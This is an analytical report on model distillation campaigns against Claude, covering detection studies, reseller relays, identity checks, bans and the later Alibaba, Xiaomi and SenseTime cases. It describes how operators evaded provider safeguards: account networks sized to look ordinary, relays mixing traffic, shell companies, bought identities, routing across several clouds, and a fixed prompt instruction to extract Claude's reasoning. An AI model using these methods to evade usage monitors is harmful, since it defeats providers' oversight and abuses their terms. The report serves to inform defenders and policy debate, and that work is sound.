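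Anthropic hasn't published how its detectors work, but an independent researcher has tested ways to detect distillation spread across many accounts. In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) planted 50 accounts among real chatbot conversations and split one distillation campaign between them, with each account sending about as many prompts as a typical user. Monitors that judged accounts one by one caught essentially nothing. A monitor that looked for groups of accounts whose subjects were unusual when taken together caught the simplest campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%.

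Those conditions were favourable because the planted accounts made up at least 14% of the total in each test. When the share fell to 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that was both sensitive and reliable. Anthropic has far more customers than the tests had accounts, but it also has payment and network records, which Khilar deliberately left out.

Timing gives a separate clue. Khilar (2026), in *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, gives the example of eight copies of a program sharing 40 accounts. Each copy sends a request, waits for the full answer, then sends the next request from another account. Any one account is busy at some moments and idle at others, but the number of busy accounts stays close to eight. Forty unrelated people would produce a total that rises and falls much more. If $X_i$ is the number of unanswered requests on account *i* at a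 given moment, the comparison is

$$R=\frac{\mathrm{Var}\left(\sum_i X_i\right)}{\sum_i \mathrm{Var}(X_i)}$$

For unrelated users the variances add up, so *R* is about 1. If the eight programs never paused, the total would never change and *R* would be 0. Khilar used this and related statistics to extend a list of suspects. Given a fifth of a group's accounts and 20 minutes of timestamps, the statistics ranked a hidden member above an unrelated account 92% to 100% of the time, for several common ways of sharing out requests.

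But a legitimate company that spreads its work over several accounts produces the same pattern, and one of the groups in Khilar's test was such a company. Khilar writes that timing shows that "accounts share machinery, not why". Timing and a shared credit card can both show that one operator runs many accounts, but evidence that the operator is collecting training data has to come from the prompts.

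### Tying the accounts to a company

The operator of the accounts may also be a reseller with many customers. Anthropic says the laboratories bought access through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic therefore had to work out which requests came from which customer, and it says it did this "with high confidence" for all three laboratories.

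| Evidence | Used against | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| IP addresses and other technical infrastructure | all three | nothing, because Anthropic published no addresses |
| Request metadata traced to individual researchers | DeepSeek | nothing, because Anthropic named no researchers |
| Request metadata matched to senior employees' public profiles | Moonshot | the profiles are public, but Anthropic didn't say whose they were |
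| Timing matched to a public product roadmap | MiniMax | the roadmap is public, but the dates of the traffic are not |
| Reports from other companies that saw the same activity | some of the campaigns | nothing, because Anthropic didn't name the companies |

Request metadata is the information that accompanies a prompt, such as which software sent it. Anthropic hasn't said which details it used. If they matched senior Moonshot employees, this is strong evidence that people at Moonshot were using Claude, since a reseller would have little reason to attach those details to anyone else's requests. The match is weaker evidence that Moonshot sent all 3.4 million exchanges. An IP address is weaker still when requests go through a reseller, because it may identify only the reseller. Anthropic later found requests from several laboratories passing through the same pool of accounts, so one company's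 traffic could easily be counted as another's.

Outsiders therefore can't complete any of the five checks. Anthropic has the same reason as OpenAI to keep its methods private, and naming researchers would expose them to accusations they couldn't easily answer. But Anthropic could have published the dates and daily volumes of each campaign without much risk, so that readers could compare them with MiniMax's roadmap themselves.

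Outside sources offer some support for the general pattern. OpenAI had made similar accusations against DeepSeek, and Google's threat intelligence group reported attempts to extract Gemini's abilities, as Just Security notes. In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI included all three laboratories among the six they accused. But Anthropic had said in February that it was sharing technical indicators with the authorities, so the agencies may have relied partly on the same evidence.

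### The MiniMax campaign

Anthropic discovered MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. Anthropic could therefore observe the process from data collection to the model's launch. The requests concentrated on agentic coding, in which a model writes and runs software over many steps, and on choosing and coordinating tools. Anthropic identified MiniMax from request metadata and infrastructure, then confirmed the timing against MiniMax's published product plans.

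During the campaign Anthropic released a new Claude model. Within 24 hours, it says, MiniMax had redirected nearly half its traffic to it.

A laboratory that is distilling Claude and still collecting data has good reason to switch to a newer version at once, because imitation works better with a better teacher model. A change that large within a day also suggests that a few people controlled the traffic through software in which the choice of Claude model was a setting. But a company that was testing Claude, or whose programmers were using it for their own work, would also want the newest version, so the switch is better evidence of central control than of what MiniMax did with the answers.

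The match between the traffic and the product plans could be stronger evidence of purpose. Ordinary use would not easily explain traffic that rose before a planned release and fell once training had to finish. Anthropic published neither the dates nor the names of the two models, so nobody else can tell how close the match was.

The episode was discouraging for enforcement, whatever MiniMax was doing. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, yet a Chinese company with working accounts got the new model at about the same time as paying customers elsewhere. Anthropic hasn't said when it closed those accounts. If it watched until MiniMax's launch, as its description implies, some of the 13 million exchanges may have come after it noticed the campaign. Its defences have apparently improved since then. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) cites early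 evidence that new methods had cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99 percent.

### How much data this was

Anthropic counted exchanges, but developers measure training data in tokens. Suppose each answer was 2,000 tokens long, about 1,500 English words, and cost $15 per million tokens, the list price for output from Anthropic's mid-range Sonnet models. Then:

$$16{,}000{,}000\times 2{,}000 = 32\text{ billion tokens},\qquad 32{,}000\times \$15=\$480{,}000$$

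| | Exchanges | Output tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 300 million | $4,500 |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 6.8 billion | $102,000 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 26 billion | $390,000 |
| Anthropic's rounded total | 16 million | 32 billion | $480,000 |

The three rows add up to slightly more than the total because Anthropic rounded it down.

The real cost could be several times higher. Providers also charge for prompts, and a coding agent sends much of its previous work back to the model at every step. If each exchange included 20,000 prompt tokens at $3 per million, the prompts would add $960,000. The answers may also have been longer. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange and estimated a total of 150 to 400 billion tokens for Moonshot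 and MiniMax together. If all of those were output tokens, they would cost $2.3 million to $6 million at the same output price of $15 per million. The top of that range is slightly more than the cost of the chip time for DeepSeek's V3.

This is too little text to train a language model from scratch, since even 32 billion tokens is about 0.2% of what V3 trained on. Fine-tuning needs much less. Olmo 3's fine-tuning set had 20 billion tokens, and Lambert thinks a set ten times larger would be very reasonable. At 2,000 tokens per exchange, MiniMax alone collected more than Olmo 3 used, which could plausibly have made its models noticeably better at writing software.

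Lambert says, however, that researchers have often seen a teacher's outputs unexpectedly make a student worse, and that working out how to combine them with a laboratory's other data is itself a research problem. Claude's answers also cannot replace the student's own attempts in reinforcement learning. Generating those attempts takes most of the computing power at that stage, and the laboratory has to supply it.

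DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are harder to judge. Lambert described them as "only scratching the surface" and expected them to have a negligible effect on V4, DeepSeek's next major model. He suspected that a small team was experimenting and that much of the company didn't know about it.

Small data sets can still help a model that lacks the skill being taught, as they did in the Shanghai project. Khilar raised a very small model's score on grade-school mathematics by 10.4 percentage points with 3,000 questions and answers. DeepSeek's own data set for distilling R1 into smaller models was only about five times the size of what it allegedly took from Claude. But DeepSeek already had strong reasoning models of its own by 2026, so a few hundred thousand more examples of reasoning would probably have added little.

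Grades might have been more useful. DeepSeek used four judgements per pair of answers to train R1's helpfulness scorer. At that rate, the 150,000 exchanges in the smallest campaign would cover 37,500 pairs, more than half of what the scorer needed. According to Anthropic's description, however, DeepSeek did not use all of the exchanges for grading.

Anthropic answered the objection about scale in its September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), saying its own research had found that distillation could bring significant gains with fewer exchanges than the campaigns had collected. Anthropic published no details of the experiments. The campaigns for which the report gives totals each involved at least 400,000 exchanges, so the finding doesn't necessarily apply to 150,000 exchanges.

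Lambert concluded that Anthropic was right to be concerned but that distillation was not crucial to the Chinese laboratories' abilities. The essay *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (June 2026) similarly describes frontier data as a good way to get a model started on reasoning but far from the main driver of Chinese progress.

### Testing and ordinary coding

A laboratory might also send Claude millions of prompts to test it, without training on the answers. Testing is also the innocent explanation for the traffic Microsoft saw in 2024, and it can look just like distillation. In Khilar's experiment, harmless groups used 3 or 10 accounts to ask a model a standard set of mathematics questions. They set off the alarm in 79% to 80% of weeks, as often as real distillation did.

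MiniMax sent too many requests for testing to be a likely explanation. If a coding test has 500 tasks and Claude needs 100 exchanges for each, one run takes 50,000 exchanges, and MiniMax's 13 million would cover 260 runs. A laboratory must test its own model repeatedly as training changes it, but it needs only a few runs of each Claude model for comparison. DeepSeek's total would cover only three runs, so volume alone can't rule out testing there. The content of DeepSeek's requests is better evidence against testing, because someone measuring Claude's ability has no obvious need to have Claude reconstruct the reasoning behind an answer that is already complete, or rewrite questions about dissidents.

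Ordinary programming is a more serious alternative explanation for MiniMax's 13 million exchanges. Every step a coding agent takes can count as an exchange, and a programmer who uses one all day might generate 500 a day. At that rate, 200 programmers would reach 13 million in 130 working days, or about six months. Anthropic didn't say how long the campaign lasted. Ordinary programming would break only Anthropic's regional rule.

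Anthropic says the volume, structure and focus of the prompts in all three campaigns differed from normal use. That may well be true, but the only sample prompt Anthropic published is about data analysis, and it didn't say which laboratory's prompts the sample resembled. The published evidence of purpose is strongest for DeepSeek's campaign, the smallest of the three, and thin for MiniMax's, the largest.

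The September report made the training explanation for MiniMax more likely. Anthropic said that MiniMax had used a shell company to set up a resale service offering only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. It inferred that the purpose was to harvest customers' conversations. If that is right, MiniMax could train on exchanges that its customers used for ordinary coding.

### Chip controls

Anthropic has long argued for limiting China's access to advanced chips, and it published the accusation while Washington was debating whether to tighten or loosen those limits, as VentureBeat reported. In January 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that he was "not taking any position" on reports of distillation and would take DeepSeek at its word about how it trained its model. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that Chinese laboratories' rapid progress depended "in significant part" on what they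 extracted from American models, which would mean that this progress doesn't show that chip controls have failed.

Anthropic's interest in the policy is a reason to separate what it observed in its own systems from what it concluded about Chinese progress, which it was in a much worse position to measure. That interest doesn't make the traffic records false, but sixteen million exchanges don't directly show how good Kimi or MiniMax's models would have been without them.

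Anthropic also claimed that distillation at scale requires advanced chips, which the arithmetic only partly supports. At the rate of V3's initial training, one pass over 32 billion tokens would take about 5,760 chip-hours, or $11,500 at $2 an hour. Imitation is cheap, then, and VentureBeat cites a Stanford and University of Washington team that built a small reasoning model in 26 minutes for under $50. The chips matter for building a good enough student model first, and for the reinforcement learning that follows imitation.

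Anthropic's claim that distillation weakens chip controls is better supported. Claude runs on computers that Anthropic pays for, so a laboratory short of chips can buy the results of computing it couldn't do itself. Interconnects makes the same point about API access in general, noting that reaching a banned model is far easier than smuggling in tens of thousands of chips. Lambert thinks Anthropic's critics are right to doubt distillation's effect on Chinese models. He also believes that restricting chip sales would do much more than trying to stop distillation, which he considers almost impossible to prevent completely.

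### The response

None of the three companies had responded when TechInformed reported the accusation. DeepSeek's earlier denial concerned R1 and OpenAI's models, so it doesn't cover Claude. As of October 2026, Moonshot had neither confirmed nor denied that data of this kind went into its newest model, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). China's commerce ministry rejects all such accusations.

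*Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026), published in Fortune the day after the disclosure, reports that much of the public reaction in the United States was mocking. Five months earlier, Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries to train Claude. Comparing the two cases is embarrassing for Anthropic but doesn't help establish who ran the 24,000 accounts. A lawsuit against the laboratories might have forced both sides to produce records that would settle that question, but Anthropic had not announced one when the article was published.

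## Resellers of blocked access and the limits of account controls

The reseller that Anthropic found running more than 20,000 accounts at once belongs to a large and open trade. People in China call such a business a transfer station (中转站), or relay. It keeps a server outside the country and a pool of accounts with American AI companies. Customers send their requests to the server and pay in yuan through WeChat or Alipay. The server forwards each request under one of the pooled accounts and returns the answer. Qian explains in *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* that customers therefore need neither a foreign credit card nor a VPN, a service that disguises where a user is.

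### Sellers and customers

Almost anyone can open a transfer station. Free software handles the forwarding and billing, which keeps the start-up cost low. One operator interviewed in China Newsweek's *这门“躺赚”的生意，要凉了？* (2026) put it at 2,000 to 5,000 yuan (roughly $300 to $700). The article also mentions a factory worker who built a site by following a tutorial and was soon taking in thousands of yuan a day. An occupant of an ordinary office building in Beijing's Haidian district told The Information that six of the building's roughly 30 tenants sell access to Claude and similar models (*How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*).

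Nobody knows how big the trade is. The security company Team Cymru confirmed 10,867 relay servers in eight days of scanning and later counted more than 80,000 (Markovic, 2026, *80,000 relay servers help users in China...*). There are fewer businesses than servers, since a reseller may run several and some developers run one for their own use. The first 10,867 servers were spread over 457 networks, and no hosting company had more than about 11% of them, so no single one could shut the trade down.

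The customers include professors, students, programmers and hobbyists. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) checked the published code behind papers from two 2024 AI conferences and found 92 projects that used a commercial language model through an API, 21 of them through at least one reseller. A search for the resellers' addresses in other published code led to 17 services and 187 papers, most by authors in places such as China where the providers restrict access. The researchers who used resellers left the addresses in public code, which suggests that they didn't consider what they were doing very secret.

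### How resellers undercut the official price

Lenhard (2026) ranked 49 relays by price in *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud*. The cheapest typically charged 97.8% less than the official rate, and one package offered $3,333 of Anthropic credit for 425 yuan, or about $60. Qian gives a more common price of one yuan, about 14 cents, for a dollar's worth of tokens.

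Part of the discount comes from Anthropic's pricing. A subscription costs a flat fee, while the API charges by the token, so someone who uses a subscription heavily pays far less per token. Resellers divide one $200-a-month plan among many customers. To break even while charging 10% of the API price, a reseller has to sell usage worth $2,000 at API prices from each plan every month. One operator told China Newsweek that he had served dozens of people from a single account in a day, and that he considered this legal.

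Resellers also collect the free credit that comes with new accounts, buy other people's unused quota, and exploit discounts meant for students and companies. A $5 credit resold at 10% of face value brings in only 50 cents, so it is profitable only if creating the account costs less than that. Accounts paid for with stolen credit cards cost the reseller almost nothing, but Qian couldn't establish how common they are. The operator who shared his account thought that any reseller whose costs were below a tenth of the official price was probably getting its supply illegally.

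Some resellers save money by cheating their customers. Zhang and colleagues tested eight models at each of three popular resellers, comparing the answers to a set of questions with the known habits of many models. Of the 24 combinations, 11 failed to match the model on sale. The method was right 96% of the time on services the team had set up itself, so error alone is unlikely to explain the result. Three of the mismatches show how the prices worked:

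| Model on sale | Closest match | Price compared with the official one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight Chinese model | the same |
| GPT-4o mini | Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight Chinese model | 9% higher |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | about seven times as high |

Paying more didn't buy a more faithful service, and getting the right model didn't guarantee good answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the identity test at all three resellers, but its score on a set of medical questions fell from 84% through Google to about 37% through each reseller. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers had cut back the model's reasoning to save money.

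A laboratory that buys training data this way runs the same risk as other buyers. It could pay for GPT-5's answers and end up distilling GLM-4-9B, a model made by Z.AI, one of the six companies in the U.S. advisory.

The last source of income is the customers' data. A relay's server handles every prompt and answer, and some Chinese developers told Qian that relays offer cheap access only to attract customers and make their real profit by selling the records. Qian treats this as unverified, but China's Ministry of State Security issued a similar warning in June 2026. Jiang (2026), in *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models*, reports that the ministry described a market of legitimate and unreliable operators, some of which stored users' data without adequate encryption. According to China Newsweek, the ministry added that some relays sold the data to model developers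 for training. It named no buyers. The ministry wants to discourage Chinese users from sending data abroad, but it had no obvious reason to invent a practice that embarrasses Chinese AI companies.

### Ordinary prompts that become training data

When a request comes through a relay, the provider sees the relay's address and account but not who wrote the request, so the 20,000-account network could hide distillation among other customers' requests. MITRE's *AI Service Proxies*, an entry in a catalogue of attack techniques, also warns that mixed traffic can hide misuse.

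Team Cymru, observing from the outside, found 17 relays that had sent about 81 gigabytes to Anthropic's API and received about 1.4 gigabytes back. Markovic notes that this could be consistent with automated, large-scale querying, but the researchers couldn't read the prompts and so couldn't tell whether it was distillation. The traffic looks at least as much like ordinary programming, because a coding agent keeps resending its earlier work and so uploads far more than it receives, whereas someone collecting long worked solutions would expect more text back. The amount received was also modest. At four bytes per token, it comes to about 350 million tokens, close to the earlier estimate for DeepSeek's campaign.

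If relays sell their records, reading the prompts wouldn't reveal whether the answers will be used to train another model. Suppose a programmer in Hangzhou asks Claude to fix a real bug, and the relay later sells the conversation to an AI laboratory. The prompt was ordinary when Anthropic received it, and no detector could have linked it to training because the programmer had no such purpose. Anthropic suspects that MiniMax set up its resale service to collect this kind of material.

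These records could be very good training data, because they contain real tasks along with the user's corrections. They would need a lot of cleaning, since the provider may have hidden the reasoning and the relay may have substituted a different model. Qian points to several public data sets of Claude's reasoning with no clear source, though nothing ties them to relays.

### Blocking countries and owners

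OpenAI began blocking API traffic from China and other unsupported countries in July 2024. A country block stops developers whose software connects directly from a Chinese address, but it does little against those who connect through a relay in another country. It therefore mostly affects people who weren't hiding their location, including small companies that had built products on GPT and had to replace it at short notice. Qian notes that Singapore had the world's highest use of Claude per person in April 2026, and acknowledges that she reaches Claude from mainland China through a Singapore connection. Singapore also has many programmers of its own, so the ranking can't show how many others do the same.

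Anthropic describes the block as its own decision, made for national security reasons, whereas Chainalysis' *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026) attributes it to the U.S. government.

On 5 September 2025 Anthropic added a rule against serving any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in China or another unsupported region, wherever the organisation operates. This closed a loophole, because a Chinese company could previously have signed up through a subsidiary in Singapore. The rule also excludes a German manufacturer with a Chinese parent, even if none of its staff have worked in China or want to build a language model.

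The rule hasn't stopped large Chinese companies from using Claude. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that firms including Ant Group, the payments company, were using Claude's coding tools through cloud providers and overseas affiliates. Five employees of ByteDance, TikTok's parent, told the paper that their employer didn't help anyone get Claude but had started reimbursing engineers for personal subscriptions, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *AI丨Anthropic據報加大力道封堵 防中企繞道用Claude*. An ownership check can't catch these subscriptions because the customer is an individual, not a company. *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions* (Chang, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded by stepping up detection.

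Resellers have also adapted to the rule. They set up shell companies in Southeast Asia, the Middle East and the United States to sign contracts with Anthropic or Amazon's cloud division, according to IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026), which relays a Korean newspaper's summary of The Information's reporting. To apply the ownership rule to such a company, Anthropic has to find out who controls it, and the company's registration papers may not show that.

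### Checking identities

Opening a Claude account requires a phone number, a foreign credit card and a matching billing address. According to Okta's *free tokens for sale*, Anthropic also began asking some users in April 2026 for a government ID and a live selfie, which the verification company Persona checks. Certain kinds of use, or warning signs on the account, trigger the request.

These checks apply to the account holder, so a relay's customers never encounter them, and the provider doesn't see how those customers pay. Chainalysis surveyed 100 relays and found that 40 accepted cryptocurrency, mostly stablecoins, whose value is tied to a currency such as the dollar. Payments from wallets with suspected Chinese links rose after American model releases, which suggests demand for the newest models, though Chainalysis says its data can't confirm the cause.

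Qian argues that each new check has created a business that defeats it. Criminals can already fake documents and faces with AI, and agents recruit real people in poorer countries to go through verification. She cites Worldcoin, which identifies people by iris scans, as a precedent. Brokers obtained scans in Cambodia and Kenya and sold them for less than $30 each.

But $30 is quite a lot in this market. If an identity for a Claude account cost that much, identities for the 24,000 accounts in Anthropic's three cases would have cost $720,000, more than the $480,000 that the answers would have cost on the lower estimate. A reseller facing that bill would have to put more traffic through fewer accounts, which would make each one more conspicuous. So identity checks could be useful even though people can beat them. But they would have to cover most accounts, and Anthropic's cover only some.

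Honest customers have to hand over sensitive documents, and Anthropic has tightened verification for students, security researchers and start-ups because fraudsters often abused those programmes. Okta also reports that Anthropic built a system to detect account abuse in Asian time zones, which it plans to remove now that it has other methods. Such a system can put a legitimate user, such as a programmer in Seoul, under suspicion for working the same hours as a reseller. Qian worries most about the people who sell scans of their faces, since a criminal can reuse a scan to open a fraudulent bank account in the seller's name.

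### Limiting use and closing accounts

Usage limits target the reseller's profit, because sharing a subscription is profitable only if the reseller can use nearly all of it. Anthropic announced weekly limits for Claude subscribers in July 2025, citing resale, account sharing and people who ran the model around the clock. It expected the limits to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers. The NSA, CISA and the FBI recommend watching for subscriptions with unusually high use and for new accounts that reach their usage limit immediately. The agencies say Chinese AI companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers.

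A keen programmer can look much like a reseller on the day they sign up, so strict limits will annoy some of the best customers. A reseller can get around a limit by adding accounts, so limits work better when new accounts are expensive.

Bans have the same weakness. Anthropic says that when it bans one account in these networks, another takes its place. Qian says a replacement relay can be running within hours, because the businesses that supply accounts and the customers who want them remain.

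Closing accounts faster raises resellers' costs, though. A $200 monthly plan costs about $50 a week. If Anthropic closes the account after one week, the reseller has paid $200 for that week and must charge about four times as much to break even. Resellers can pass some of the loss on to customers, who complain on Chinese social media about operators who vanish with their prepaid balances after a ban. Four of the 17 services that Zhang and colleagues identified had closed by the time they finished their paper, although nobody established why.

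Bans can also make the remaining traffic harder to understand. *Why are the tokens so cheap in China?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, says its writer was using a relay because Anthropic had been cracking down on people who connected through VPNs, and calls the relay a "lifeline". Someone with their own account, even a forbidden one, looks like one person to Anthropic, but when they move to a relay, their requests are mixed with those of its other users.

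### The same model from several sellers

Anthropic sells Claude directly and through cloud platforms such as Amazon's and Microsoft's. Aggregators offer it too. OpenRouter, the best known, offers more than 400 models through one connection and charges a 5% fee, according to China Newsweek. Unlike a transfer station, it discloses where it sends requests.

This is convenient for customers, but each seller sees only part of what a customer does. The hydra networks Anthropic described spread their traffic across Anthropic's API and other companies' clouds. The U.S. agencies say Chinese companies also switch automatically to another route when a provider blocks one. If a distiller divides its requests equally among four sellers, each sees only a quarter of the campaign, mixed in with other customers' requests. Khilar's tests suggest that a smaller share is harder to detect.

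Companies selling the same model can also set different rules. When OpenAI blocked China in 2024, Microsoft said that eligible Chinese customers could still use OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, on servers outside China. Two years later, Chinese firms reportedly used Azure as one route to Claude, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban*.

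The agencies propose that model providers, clouds and aggregators correlate their records. Anthropic already shares technical indicators with other laboratories and cloud companies, and Team Cymru has given the affected providers the addresses of the relays it found. Suspicious addresses are fairly easy to share, but prompts are much harder, because many businesses use a cloud platform precisely to keep their data away from the model's developer. Amazon, for example, promises that developers whose models it hosts can't see customers' prompts. A system that let Anthropic trace a distiller across every cloud could also let it read the prompts of other customers, such as banks, that had paid for privacy.

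### Should the law require identification?

Banks must verify who their customers are, and governments could put a similar duty on companies that sell computing power or access to AI models. In January 2024 the U.S. Commerce Department proposed requiring cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and make sure that their foreign resellers did so too. But the proposal covered only services on which customers can run software they choose. That includes renting a server to train a model but doesn't obviously include buying Claude's answers through an API, so a rule against distillation would need a broader definition.

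The best argument for a legal duty to check customers' identities is that voluntary checks penalise whoever adopts them. If only Anthropic asks for a passport, it loses honest customers who find the request intrusive, and resellers move to a cloud platform that doesn't ask. A common rule would remove both problems, at least among American sellers. It could also require corporate customers to disclose who ultimately owns them, making it harder to use a shell company to get around Anthropic's ownership rule.

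Exempting small customers would keep the cost of checks down, but it is hard to set a usage threshold for the exemption. The accounts in Anthropic's three cases were, on average, no more active than an ordinary programmer's might be. If the threshold is high enough to exempt that programmer, a reseller can stay below it by spreading traffic over more accounts. Lowering it enough to catch the reseller means sellers have to check a large share of their legitimate users. Big companies could absorb that expense more easily than a small aggregator.

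Privacy is the more serious objection. People ask AI models about their health, their legal problems and their politics, and verification attaches their names to those questions. Stolen identity records would be valuable to criminals, and some lawful users have no suitable document to show. Requiring verification only for companies and very large accounts would avoid most of this harm, but networks of small accounts would have to be caught by detectors and banned. That seems reasonable, since a shell company with a business contract can probably send far more traffic than any personal account.

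Chinese law might bind an operator in Beijing, even though no American rule would. In May 2026 the operator of a Shanghai relay announced that police had detained him for 37 days for illegally obtaining access to models. Shao Shiwei, a Shanghai defence lawyer, told China Newsweek that getting around a foreign provider's technical protections can count as intruding into a computer system under Chinese criminal law. She thought the operator of a medium-sized relay could face three to seven years in prison. After the arrest, some operators closed, and a supplier began demanding business licences from the relays it served. Qian had written that the Chinese government was not especially motivated to keep developers away from American models, and one arrest doesn't show that this has changed.

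Zhang and colleagues suggest reducing demand instead, through academic discounts, sponsored research access, and collaborations in which co-authors in supported countries run the queries. These measures would not reduce demand from programmers, who make up much of the market, and Anthropic may not want to give Chinese researchers more access to Claude by any route. But a university team that could legally use GPT-5 would have little reason to buy access from a relay that might substitute GLM-4-9B.

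## Alibaba and the campaigns that followed the bans

In June 2026 Anthropic reported a campaign almost twice as large as the three February ones combined. It attributed the campaign to operators affiliated with Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and technology company, and its AI laboratory, Qwen. Anthropic said they used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June. It made the accusation in a 10 June letter to Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, according to Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*.

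The letter reached the press two weeks later. Ars Technica's *Anthropic says Alibaba must be punished for largest Claude cloning attack* (2026) quotes Anthropic as offering the senators "new, confidential evidence". The operators had mainly targeted software engineering, agentic reasoning and "long-horizon tasks", which take an agent many steps. As in February, the average account's activity was ordinary, at about 26 requests a day.

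Alibaba had no comment, Eastland reported for Bloomberg in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of ‘illicitly’ accessing AI models*. Its shares fell by as much as 4.8% in Hong Kong. Eastland also reported that Anthropic wanted the government to penalise companies that distil without permission, keep its controls on chips, and give clearer antitrust guidance so that American laboratories could share more information about distillers. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and cheap Chinese imitations threatened its business.

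Alibaba didn't answer the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, either. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) instead quoted Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at SenseTime, a Chinese AI company that Anthropic also accused less than three months later. Tian attributed the accusation against Alibaba to American anxiety about losing technological dominance. That anxiety may explain why Anthropic wrote to senators, but it isn't evidence about whether Alibaba's staff ran the accounts.

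### From 29 million to 151 million

On 10 September Anthropic published a much fuller account in its report on misuse of Claude. The report named seven Chinese laboratories and gave counts for five of them. The daily averages below assume that each campaign ran throughout the period.

| Laboratory | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
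| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |
| SenseTime and MiniMax | not published | not published | |

Anthropic calls the Alibaba campaign GTG-16005. It says the operators added a fixed instruction to each request, which made Claude Opus 4.6 or 4.7 write its reasoning between text tags before answering. They then turned the results into fine-tuning examples for Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. At its peak, the campaign produced nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about 850 per account.

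Anthropic doesn't say whether the 151 million exchanges include the 28.8 million reported in June, but they probably include most of that earlier figure. Anthropic describes the 151 million as the traffic attributable to Alibaba from May to July, and 36 of the 45 days covered by the June letter fall within those months. If traffic was steady, about 23 million of the 28.8 million exchanges took place on those 36 days and should be included in both figures. The total from 22 April to the end of July would then be about 157 million exchanges, rather than the 180 million obtained by adding the two figures.

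On the same assumption, about 128 million exchanges took place in the eight weeks after 5 June, or 2.3 million a day. That is more than three times the rate in the letter, and Alibaba would have had to sustain about three-quarters of its peak rate throughout. This is possible, but Anthropic may also have found more of Alibaba's May traffic after writing to the senators, in which case the true increase was smaller.

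Unlike DeepSeek's February campaign, Alibaba's was clearly large enough to matter. At 2,000 tokens per answer, 151 million exchanges would yield about 300 billion tokens, fifteen times as much text as Olmo 3's fine-tuning set. Some of it may not have been training data. Anthropic says Alibaba also used Claude to build software for developing models, set up reinforcement learning tasks and research new model designs, but Anthropic doesn't give a separate count for these uses.

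That engineering work may partly explain why Anthropic is so confident about who was behind the accounts. People who ask Claude to fix their company's internal software usually have to show it some of that software, which identifies them better than an IP address does. But Anthropic published none of this material, so outsiders can't check the attribution to Alibaba, just as they couldn't check the February attributions.

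### Bought, replayed and forwarded conversations

Alibaba mostly sent Claude prompts of its own. Anthropic says other laboratories obtained training data from real users' conversations without the users' knowledge.

SenseTime bought transcripts of users' conversations with Claude from data vendors. The users had accessed Claude through applications or routing services that recorded the conversations and sold them. China's Ministry of State Security had warned of such sales without naming a buyer, and Anthropic has now named SenseTime as one. Anthropic says SenseTime also used Claude to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor training runs, which is probably how Anthropic learned of the purchases.

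Xiaomi, best known for its phones, saved its customers' conversations and coding sessions with its MiMo models, then replayed them to Claude through more than 1,500 accounts. The customers never saw Claude's answers. Xiaomi used Claude to turn long conversations into cleaner examples, reconstruct the software environments programmers had been working in, and judge the quality of answers. It could use the results for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi offered a free trial of its MiMo-V2-Pro model, and later extended it, to attract foreign developers whose sessions it could replay. Anthropic's only evidence is that most of the replaying began as the trial was ending. This is weak evidence of Xiaomi's intentions, because companies often promote new models with free trials.

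According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek went further and used Claude to answer their own customers, the reverse of what resellers had done by selling cheap Chinese models under American names. Anthropic says that in one ten-day period Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests meant for Kimi to Claude, showed customers the replies as if Kimi had written them, and saved at least some of the exchanges. DeepSeek allegedly checked incoming requests for text that identified coding tools such as Claude Code or OpenCode, tagged those users, and sent some of their requests to Claude Opus.

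A laboratory that forwards its customers' requests to another company's model gets a good answer for the customer and a training example for itself, so it is difficult to say what the practice was mainly for. Moonshot may have wanted Kimi to look better than it was, or may have had too few chips to serve its customers. But Anthropic also says that Moonshot built software to extract Claude's reasoning from the saved exchanges, which it would have needed only if it wanted the data.

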